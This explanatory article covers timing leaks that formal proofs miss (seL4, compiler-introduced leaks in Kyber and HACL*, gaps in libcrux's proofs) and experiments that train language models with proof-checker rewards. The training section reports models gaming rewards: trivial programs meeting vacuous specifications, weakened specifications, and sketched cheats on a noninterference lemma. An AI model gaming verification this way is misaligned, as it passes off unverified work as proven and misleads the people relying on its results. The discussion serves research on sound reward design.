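According to seL4's list of assumptions, the proof covers every place in the kernel where one program could store information for another to read, but it does not cover timing channels. For example, one program's use of the processor's cache can slow down another program, which can measure the delay. The developers have built mechanisms to prevent this, called time protection, and are working towards a proof.

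Liang (2025) points out in *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection* that even if a C program behaves like a simpler model that touches only certain memory addresses, the program may touch others, since it can get the same results in a different way. The addresses matter because they affect the cache and therefore the timing.

The seL4 proof also does not cover information that the policy allows a program to send. A login program with the early-exit PIN check would leak as much on seL4 as on any other system, because the policy has to let the program respond to the person logging in.

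### Safe source code and leaky machine code

A compiler can put a timing leak into code that someone wrote carefully to avoid one. Kyber, now standardized as ML-KEM, is a method for agreeing on a secret key that should withstand quantum computers. One of its functions turns each bit of a secret message into a number, either 0 or 1665. The authors of the reference code avoided branching on the bit. In simplified form, they wrote:

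```c
mask = -bit;                 /* all zeros or all ones */
coefficient = mask & 1665;
```

If the bit is 0, the mask is all zeros and so is the result. If the bit is 1, the mask is all ones and leaves 1665 unchanged. The processor executes the same instructions either way. But as jschanck, in *Add defenses against compiler-introduced timing leak in Kyber's poly_frommsg and similar functions*, explains, recent versions of the Clang compiler treated the code as if it were:

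```c
if (bit)
    coefficient = 1665;
else
    coefficient = 0;
```

Purnal (2024), in *Compiler-introduced timing leak in Kyber reference implementation*, found this leak in Clang versions 15 to 18 with several common settings. The timing difference was small, but a rough attack on a laptop recovered a complete secret key in about ten minutes by timing only the whole decryption operation.

Nobody had proved the reference code constant-time. It was written in a style meant to make it so, which works only if the compiler preserves that property. Clang met the usual standard for a correct compiler, which is that every run of the machine code must produce a result the source code allows. That standard applies to one run at a time, and the C language doesn't specify how long anything takes. Whether code is constant-time depends on how runs compare, so a compiler can break this property and still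 produce correct results.

The theorem that narrowing down a program's runs preserves observational determinism still holds, but it doesn't apply here if timing is part of a run, because the compiled program's runs are then no longer a subset of the source program's. A compiler could even turn the all-digits PIN check into the early-exit version, since both return the same answers. Njungle and colleagues saw no such case, but the language doesn't rule it out.

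A proof about the source code doesn't prevent the problem. In *Breaking Bad*, Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024) compiled eight cryptographic libraries for six types of processor with many versions of GCC and LLVM, the compiler framework that includes Clang. They in effect ran paired tests on the resulting machine code, running it in an emulator with different secret keys but the same random numbers and comparing the instructions and memory accesses.

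They found that the compiler had introduced differences in five of the eight libraries. Of 5,716 compiled programs, 429 (7.5%) had at least one branch that depended on a secret, and 368 (6.4%) had a memory access that did. The problem was more common on less popular processors and generally with newer compilers, which optimize more aggressively. Not every difference is useful to an attacker, but the tests could also miss leaks because they used only eight runs per function and didn't vary the random numbers.

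HACL\* was one of the five, although its developers had proved its source code free of such operations. The fault was in a function that uses a mask to choose between two values, much like the Kyber code. LLVM replaced this pattern with a general instruction for choosing a value, then translated that instruction differently for each processor. On RISC-V and 32-bit x86 processors, LLVM versions 13 to 15 produced a branch at every optimization level except the lowest. On two other types of processor, some settings produced a memory access whose address depended on the secret. The proof about the source code was still valid, but it relied on the compiler to preserve a property that compilers aren't guaranteed to preserve.

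### Keeping the compiler from adding a leak

The first repair for Kyber moved the sensitive operation to a separate file so that the compiler would not see how the program used it. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein pointed out in reply to Purnal that some compilers can optimize across files. jschanck also didn't expect the repair to work for Firefox, which combines files before compiling them.

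Bernstein preferred to combine the secret bit with a variable that is always 0 but that the compiler must assume could change. This keeps the compiler from deducing that the result has only two possible values, but it works only because compilers don't yet recognize the technique.

A more lasting solution would let programmers tell the compiler what they need. Trail of Bits' *Introducing constant-time support for LLVM to protect cryptographic code* (2025) proposes a built-in function that chooses between two values without letting the compiler turn the choice into a branch. The proposal was still being tested in May 2026, according to LLVM's *Add __builtin_ct_select for constant-time selection* (2026).

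Developers can also check the machine code. In the same discussion of Kyber, Bernstein announced that a public benchmarking project had started checking the code that each compiler produced from 1,307 implementations for secret-dependent branches and memory accesses. The tool can miss branches that its test runs don't reach. For critical functions, Bernstein recommends writing assembly code and proving it correct directly, as Amazon's s2n-bignum library does for a common key-exchange function. The proof then doesn't depend on the compiler, but developers must write separate code for each type of processor.

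### What the libcrux proofs covered

Cryspen, a company that develops verified software, maintains libcrux, a cryptographic library written in Rust. Its developers use a tool called hax to translate Rust code into F\*, where they prove that the code doesn't crash and computes the right results. Symbolic Software, a company that audits cryptographic code, began publishing reports of faults in the library in February 2026 (Symbolic Software, 2026). *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), a paper by Symbolic Software's founder, counts 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Nine were in code that the proofs didn't cover, and four were in the specifications and proofs themselves.

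One of the nine affected the code libcrux used in place of a special processor instruction on machines that lack it. The replacement was wrong, and libcrux silently produced incorrect results on those machines. Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, who wrote the faulty code, explains that the modern Arm computers used for testing never ran it. The proofs of other functions had assumed that such basic operations work as specified. An ordinary unit test on a machine without the instruction would have caught the error.

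Another fault was in libcrux's code for checking ML-DSA signatures, which also have to withstand quantum computers. The standard requires the checker to reject a signature if any number in one part of it is too large. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in CE Labs’ libcrux* (2026) shows that libcrux had doubled part of the limit. At one security level, the correct limit is 130,994, but libcrux used 262,066. The signature format can't represent any number above 131,072, so the check could never reject a signature.

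The developers had proved 27 modules of the ML-DSA code, including arithmetic and encoding, but not the main signing and checking functions. The proofs therefore covered the checker's components but not its faulty comparison. A single run with an otherwise valid signature containing the number 131,000 would have exposed the fault. Cryspen fixed it in March.

The four faults in specifications and proofs are more surprising. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) describes the first three, which concern ML-KEM, and the ML-DSA report describes the fourth.

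| What the specification or proof stated | What it should have stated | Why the error survived |
|---|---|---|
| To expand a compressed number, add 1664 before dividing by 2ᵈ | Add 2ᵈ⁻¹ | The build accepted the relevant proof without checking it |
| To encrypt, add polynomials that are in two different representations | Convert them to the same representation first | The build accepted the relevant proof without checking it |
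| Numbers read from 12 bits fit in 1 bit | They fit in 12 bits | The build skipped slow proofs by default |
| The product of x and y is x · x | It is x · y | The solver used unproved statements about the product and never saw this definition |

The first error is easy to check by hand. For d = 1, the standard requires a compressed 0 to expand to 0, as it does in the Rust code, but the specification gives 1664/2 = 832. All four errors were in the formal statements about the code rather than in the running code itself, so they did not affect users.

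Finished proofs would probably have exposed the first two errors, although Symbolic Software warns that they would only have shown that the code matched the wrong specification. The code computes the right function and the specification describes a different one, so a sound proof checker should have rejected any proof that they match. It should also have rejected the claim that 12-bit numbers fit in one bit. The developers could have discovered these three errors by running all their proofs in full, but the build skipped the proofs for the affected modules while the project's documentation listed those modules as verified.

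A full run would not have caught the multiplication error, however. The solver relied on statements about multiplication that the developers had it assume without proof, and it could not detect that the definition contradicted them. Symbolic Software gives no example of faulty code that passed because of this. But contradictory assumptions make it possible to prove anything, including that a faulty program is correct.

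In reply to the first findings, Bhargavan wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. The reply appeared on 12 February, the same day as the report on the ML-KEM specification, and doesn't discuss the errors described in that report. His statement remains true if "code" means only the Rust code that runs. However, people who use a verified library also rely on the specification being right, on someone having checked the proofs, and on the translation into F\* being accurate. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) gives examples in which hax's translation differs from the Rust code.

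Bhargavan acknowledges most of these limits. Over nine years, the developers of HACL\* twice found errors in the specifications they used and had to change both code and proofs. More often, users found faults in the small amount of unverified code around the library. Since February 2026, Cryspen has promised a security advisory for every libcrux release that fixes a bug, according to the policy in *libcrux 0.0.4*.

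The reply also states that Cryspen doesn't prove the compiled library free of timing leaks. Its developers follow careful coding practices, but they know a compiler may turn constant-time code into code with branches. The proofs that libcrux computes the right results would also hold for a version that leaked its keys through timing. Bhargavan plans to work with other researchers on verifying the machine code.

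## Training experiments with a proof checker as the reward

Proving properties of software has usually taken much longer than writing the software. Language models can now do part of this work, and developers can train them for it by rewarding output that a proof checker accepts. Because a proof covers every input, a program that violates its specification only on untested inputs can't get the reward. But the checker verifies only the properties in the specification. If a program leaks a secret through a channel that the specification leaves out, it still gets full reward.

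### What the model writes

Most of these experiments use Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. Here is the early-exit PIN check in Dafny:

```dafny
method Check(pin: seq<int>, guess: seq<int>) returns (ok: bool)
    requires |pin| == |guess|
    ensures ok == (pin == guess)
{
    var i := 0;
    while i < |guess|
        invariant 0 <= i <= |guess|
        invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> pin[k] == guess[k]
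    {
        if pin[i] != guess[i] { return false; }
        i := i + 1;
    }
    return true;
}
```

The specification consists of the `requires` and `ensures` lines. The `requires` line is a precondition that limits the inputs to PINs and guesses of equal length. The `ensures` line is a postcondition that defines the correct answer. The `invariant` lines are proof annotations that help the solver but don't affect how the program runs. Everything else is ordinary code.

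Dafny turns the program into a list of claims to prove, called proof obligations. One of them is that `pin[i]` never reads past the end of the PIN. If the solver proves them all, Dafny accepts the program. The simplest reward is 1 if Dafny accepts the program and 0 otherwise. Depending on the experiment, the model writes only the annotations, both the code and the annotations, or the specification.

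The proof-checker reward catches rare faults that tests miss. If a PIN check gave the wrong answer for a single guess out of billions, the postcondition would be false and no proof could succeed. But a version that stops at the first wrong digit still gives the right answer every time, and the postcondition doesn't restrict the number of steps, so this version earns the same reward as one that compares all the digits.

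### Accepting, rejecting and partial credit

In *Propose, Solve, Verify*, Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) trained a model using only the verdict of a proof checker called Verus. A "proposer" generated specifications, and a "solver", the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, generated Rust programs and proofs to meet them. In each round, they trained the solver to imitate its own accepted programs. They chose not to penalize rejected programs, because Verus sometimes rejects a correct program that it can't prove.

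Training started from 274 problems, and the solver was tested on two sets it had not trained on. On the first attempt, it solved 25.3% of one set and 16.2% of the other, while a solver trained only on the original 274 problems solved 11.0% of each.

A verdict of accept or reject gives little guidance when every attempt fails, which is also a weakness of the binary unit-test reward. Ma and colleagues therefore gave partial credit. For each task, they first counted the proof obligations in five categories: postconditions, preconditions of called functions, safety (such as staying within an array), loop invariants and termination. They then scored each program by a weighted average,

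Ω = Σ w·r / Σ w

where r is the share of a category's obligations that the program meets and w is the category's weight. When the model writes the code, postconditions have weight 1, preconditions and safety 0.5, and invariants and termination 0.25. Suppose a task has two postconditions, four safety obligations and one termination obligation. A program that fails one postcondition and meets everything else gets (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.25) / 1.75, or about 0.71.

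Ma and colleagues give a complete proof a bonus of 2. They subtract 1 if the model has altered the specification and 3 if it has told the checker to assume something it should have proved, and they withhold the bonus in both cases. A partial attempt that does neither therefore scores between 0 and 1. Any attempt that alters the specification scores at most 0, and any that assumes what it should have proved scores at most −2.

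Ma and colleagues' largest model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, worked as an agent for up to 20 turns per task and could read the checker's error messages between attempts. A second model, trained only to write annotations, tried to finish the first model's proofs. Most of the data came from DafnyBench, a collection of human-written Dafny programs. The researchers removed different parts of these programs to make 782 tasks that require only annotations and 750 that require both code and annotations. The table gives the share of held-out tasks on which the model's final program passed both the checker and the check for cheating.

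| Training | Annotations only | Code and annotations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 66.1% |
| Imitation of reference proofs | 60.9% | 53.2% |
| Reward for complete proofs only | 75.2% | 71.0% |
| Reward with partial credit | 76.7% | 93.5% |

Partial credit made the biggest difference when the model had to write the code as well. The scores may be slightly too high, because Ma and colleagues reported results for the version of each model that did best on the held-out tasks. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 97.6% on the code-writing tasks without this training.

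They also trained the model on SWE-Proof, which has 500 tasks based on real issues in Python projects. Its score on the code-writing tasks rose from 56.3% to 100%. For each issue, the model writes a small program that captures the required behaviour, and a checker called Nagini verifies that program, not the project's own code. Even with a perfect score, repairs to the project would still have to be tested in the usual way. When the agent also had to make those repairs, the share that passed the project's hidden tests rose from 59.6% to 72.5%.

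### Correct proofs of useless statements

In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on 618 programming puzzles with Dafny specifications. The reward was 1 for a program that passed verification, 0.1 for one that compiled but failed verification, and 0 for any that changed the specification or switched off the checker. The average reward on held-out puzzles rose from 2.2% to a peak of 58.1%.

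Tan then read some of the programs. One puzzle was about packing cowbells, and its specification required only that the answer not be negative. With clearer names, the model's solution looked like this:

```dafny
method Solve(n: int, k: int, sizes: seq<int>) returns (answer: int)
    requires ValidInput(n, k, sizes)
    ensures answer >= 0
{
    answer := 0;
}
```

The proof is valid for every input, but the program ignores the puzzle. The rules against cheating don't cover this case because the model didn't change the specification. One unit test with a nonzero expected answer would have caught the problem.

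In another puzzle, about a farm's area, the specification contained a helper function that already calculated the answer, and the model called it. That program is correct, but the task doesn't teach the model to work anything out. Tan found these patterns by examining five held-out puzzles at successive stages of training, so the examples show how the reward could rise without better programming, but not how much of the rise came from these patterns.

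To fix the problem, Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 rate 2,334 Dafny tasks on how well the specification matched the description, how much of the solution it gave away and how difficult the task was. Filtering by these ratings left 1,149 tasks. Training on them was much less successful. The held-out reward rose from 0.3% to 24.7%, then fell to 9.7%. One likely reason is that the model failed most of these tasks on every attempt and so had little to learn from.

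Tan next allowed four attempts per task and showed the model the checker's error messages. With this setup, the share of held-out tasks solved within four attempts rose from 5.4% to 31.1%. But Tan also switched to a 30-billion-parameter model and changed the reward, so the extra attempts may not explain the improvement. In the logged held-out attempts, 87 of the 90 successes came on the first try, which suggests the model rarely used the error messages to repair a proof.

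The risk of gaming the reward is greater when the model writes the specification. *Re:Form* (2025) describes an earlier project in which the Veri-Code Team at the Shanghai AI Laboratory trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to add specifications to existing Dafny programs. The team had Claude write reference specifications, then used 3,000 examples for imitation and 4,500 for reinforcement learning. When they rewarded only valid syntax and acceptance by the checker, the acceptance rate rose but the specifications got worse, because the model learned to leave out clauses that were hard to prove.

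The team's solution was an extra reward for specifications at least as strong as the reference. If P is a precondition and Q a postcondition, Dafny has to prove two statements:

P_ref ⇒ P_new

P_ref ⇒ (Q_new ⇒ Q_ref)

To earn the extra reward, a new specification must cover every input the reference covers and promise at least as much about the result. For the PIN check, "the answer is true or false" does not imply "the answer is true exactly when the guess equals the PIN", so the weaker statement doesn't earn it. The extra reward stopped the decline in quality. On 300 programs that each combined several functions, the checker accepted 14.0% of the largest model's attempts, up from 8.3% after imitation alone. However, the method can only be as good as the reference specifications, which were also written by a language model.

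Without a reference, a developer can ban the most obvious empty statements. In *SpecRL* (2026), a specification that contains "ensures true" gets no reward, because otherwise a model would score higher with an empty statement than with a meaningful one that it couldn't prove. But a ban on particular phrases would not catch "ensures answer >= 0". *Spec-Harness* (2026) uses the more general criterion that a specification should accept every correct result and reject incorrect ones. A developer can check this by testing the specification on some wrong answers, although the outcome depends on which ones the developer tries.

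Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) showed in *Verified but Vacuous* that a proof checker's acceptance rate can be misleading. They had Claude Opus 4.7 write Dafny programs for a set of simple Python problems, following a published method. Dafny accepted 1,625 of the 1,640 programs, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. For these, Dafny had confirmed properties such as termination, but not that the answers were right. In their own system, every accepted program had a postcondition linked to a separate specification, yet 11.5% of the programs in one benchmark and 14.8% in another failed hidden tests.

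A model under enough pressure might also exploit faults in the checker itself. Quinn Dougherty and Max von Hippel warn about this in *Secure Program Synthesis*, a series of essays on using formal proofs to make generated software safe. When they wrote, the proof assistant Agda had 9 open and 74 closed bug reports about ways to prove false statements. Such bugs rarely matter to a mathematician who wants a true result, but they matter more in training because it reinforces whatever the checker accepts.

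### A specification for two runs

None of these five training projects describes a reward for noninterference or any other hyperproperty. Their preconditions and postconditions relate the input of a single run to its output. Suitable examples are also scarce. *Formalization of security* (2026) finds relatively few machine-checked formalizations that deal with hyperproperties, despite their importance to security.

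The format of the tasks would not have to change much. Ma and colleagues allow a specification to include lemmas, which are statements that the model must prove but that don't run as part of the program. A lemma can mention two PINs:

```dafny
lemma NoLeak(pin1: seq<int>, pin2: seq<int>, guess: seq<int>)
    requires |pin1| == |pin2| == |guess|
    requires (pin1 == guess) == (pin2 == guess)
    ensures Steps(pin1, guess) == Steps(pin2, guess)
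```

`Steps` returns the number of digits the program compares. The second `requires` line is the permitted release, which limits the lemma to pairs of PINs that give the same answer. The PINs 1234 and 0234 with the guess 0000 are a counterexample for the early-exit version, so no model can prove the lemma for that version. For the all-digits version, `Steps` always equals the length of the guess, so the proof is easy.

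A reward that required both this lemma and the original postcondition would favour the safe version, as a reward based on paired tests does. Unlike random paired tests, it would also detect leaks with rare triggers, such as the one in the login function, because a single bad input makes the corresponding lemma false. However, the model would have to find a proof as well as write a safe program to earn the full reward, whereas a safe program passes paired tests without one.

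A model could cheat on this lemma in new ways. Dafny's lemmas can't call a method such as `Check`, so `Steps` has to describe the code separately. If the model writes that description, it can define `Steps` as always 4 and keep the early exit in the code. A trusted tool would therefore have to derive the step count from the code. The model must not control the preconditions either. Adding `requires pin1 == pin2` makes the lemma true of every program without randomness, because the lemma then compares a run with itself. Ma and colleagues' rule against changing the specification would prevent this, unless the original specification contained the same mistake.

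Even an honest proof of the lemma would apply only to the source code, and a compiler could still add a timing leak.

### Proof steps for two copies of a circuit

*SLED-IFV* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to help prove noninterference but doesn't train the model. The paper applies self-composition to digital circuits, and a solver tries to prove that an outsider sees the same thing from both copies of the circuit.

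The solver often gets stuck on details that a person would ignore. Claude Opus 4.7 therefore reads the design and proposes one or both of two kinds of help:

- **A summary** replaces a complicated part of the circuit with a simple rule about its inputs and outputs. The solver must first prove that the real part obeys the rule.
- **A link** states that something public stays the same in both copies, such as a counter. The solver must prove the link along with the original requirement.

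Ibex, a small processor, shows why a link helps. The secret is a word in its memory, and the outsider sees when and where the processor accesses memory. If the program is constant-time, both copies should go through the same sequence of control states. The solver didn't find this in 12 hours, but when Claude proposed the matching states, the solver completed the proof in under a minute.

The table shows six of the nine cases. The last column includes the time for proving any summary.

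| Circuit | Solver alone | Solver with Claude's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Masked multiplier | 39.3 s | 0.8 s |
| PicoRV32 processor | 212 s | 57.7 s |
| Masked adder | 1,224 s | 2.0 s |
| HMAC circuit, slower of two cases | 8,020 s | 26.0 s |
| Ibex processor | no proof in 12 hours | 55.8 s |
| Small cipher | no proof in 12 hours | 13.8 s |

These times exclude Claude's work, which took about 25 seconds per attempt, usually for one to four attempts. Using Claude on the multiplier could therefore take longer than running the solver alone, but the extra time is negligible for the slower cases.

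A wrong proposal can waste time but can't lead to a false proof, because Claude may not change the requirement or add assumptions. Dai and colleagues also give the solver a deliberately leaky circuit and a deliberately false rule. If the solver fails to find a counterexample to either one, they reject the proposal.

A developer could use the solver's verdict as a training reward, and these safeguards would help keep it reliable. People would still have to decide, as Dai and colleagues did for every circuit, what is secret, what an outsider can see and what to assume about the surroundings.

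### Who writes the specification

In another essay in *Secure Program Synthesis*, von Hippel, Henniger, Dougherty and Miyazono argue that progress in mathematics may not solve the problem of proving software secure. A mathematical theorem is usually short, though proving it may take a brilliant idea. Proving a theorem about software often takes only routine steps, but the theorem's statement involves the whole program, so a model has to keep track of far more material. Software also changes constantly, and each change can require a new proof, so developers need proofs quickly and cheaply. Von Hippel et al. acknowledge a possible counterexample, a recent computer-checked proof about sphere packing that ran to hundreds of thousands of lines.

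Models have already written some substantial software proofs. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 proved that one stage of a compiler preserves the meaning of programs. One of the researchers had earlier tried to write this proof by hand but set it aside, partly because of its complexity. The researchers gave Claude a related proof as a template and some high-level guidance, but they seldom had to explain the reasoning.

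Proof skills also partly carry over between programming languages. After Ma and colleagues trained their model on Dafny, its score on code-writing tasks in Rust rose from 17.2% to 36.6%, although it had not trained on Rust or its checker. Tan built a whole-project benchmark from an existing effort to verify a Rust cryptography library and describes the first results as weak. There is good evidence that models can prove properties of single functions and some larger components, but less evidence that they can do so for entire projects.

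Faster proofs make it practical to ask for stronger guarantees, but somebody still has to decide what to guarantee. According to *Re:Form*, two computer scientists can need about 220 hours to write specifications for 50 beginner-level programs. At that rate, the 1,149 tasks that passed Tan's filter would take more than 5,000 hours. Specifications for real projects are longer. Half of those in SWE-Proof have at least 117 lines.

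Developers can also have a model write the specification. In *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026), for example, the model starts from a user's request and writes the specification, the code and the proof. But if the model misunderstands the request, the specification and the code may contain the same mistake, and the proof will succeed. A failed proof is also hard to interpret, because the fault may lie with the specification or with the prover. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) points out this problem and uses human-written specifications to tell which prover is reliable.

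Von Hippel, Henniger, Dougherty and Miyazono think the difficulty is more basic than the amount of work, because nobody can define security without knowing what a program does and what its users want from it. Showing a stored password, for example, is a serious fault in a login page but a normal function of a password manager. They therefore doubt that developers can build a library of security specifications and reuse it for every program. They accept that some hyperproperties make sense for many programs, but expect even these to be hard to state usefully.

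Noninterference supports both parts of this view. Its central condition is the same for every program, but the labels, the observable channels and the permitted releases vary. They vary little in cryptography, where keys are secret and an attacker can observe which branches and memory addresses the program uses. A single tool could therefore check more than a thousand implementations for leaks. In a messaging app, by contrast, the developers must decide whether a sender may learn that someone has read a message, and a proof checker can only enforce their decision.

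One reader replied that specification is easy if you divide the world up correctly, as with a sandbox, a closed environment that keeps a program from affecting anything outside it. Von Hippel answered that such a specification would have to forbid all web access, since any access can have side effects. AI companies want their models to browse the web, so they would never use that sandbox. A company could instead allow web access and require that certain secret files never influence what the program sends. This rule, a form of noninterference, would protect the files but would not stop the program from doing other harm online.
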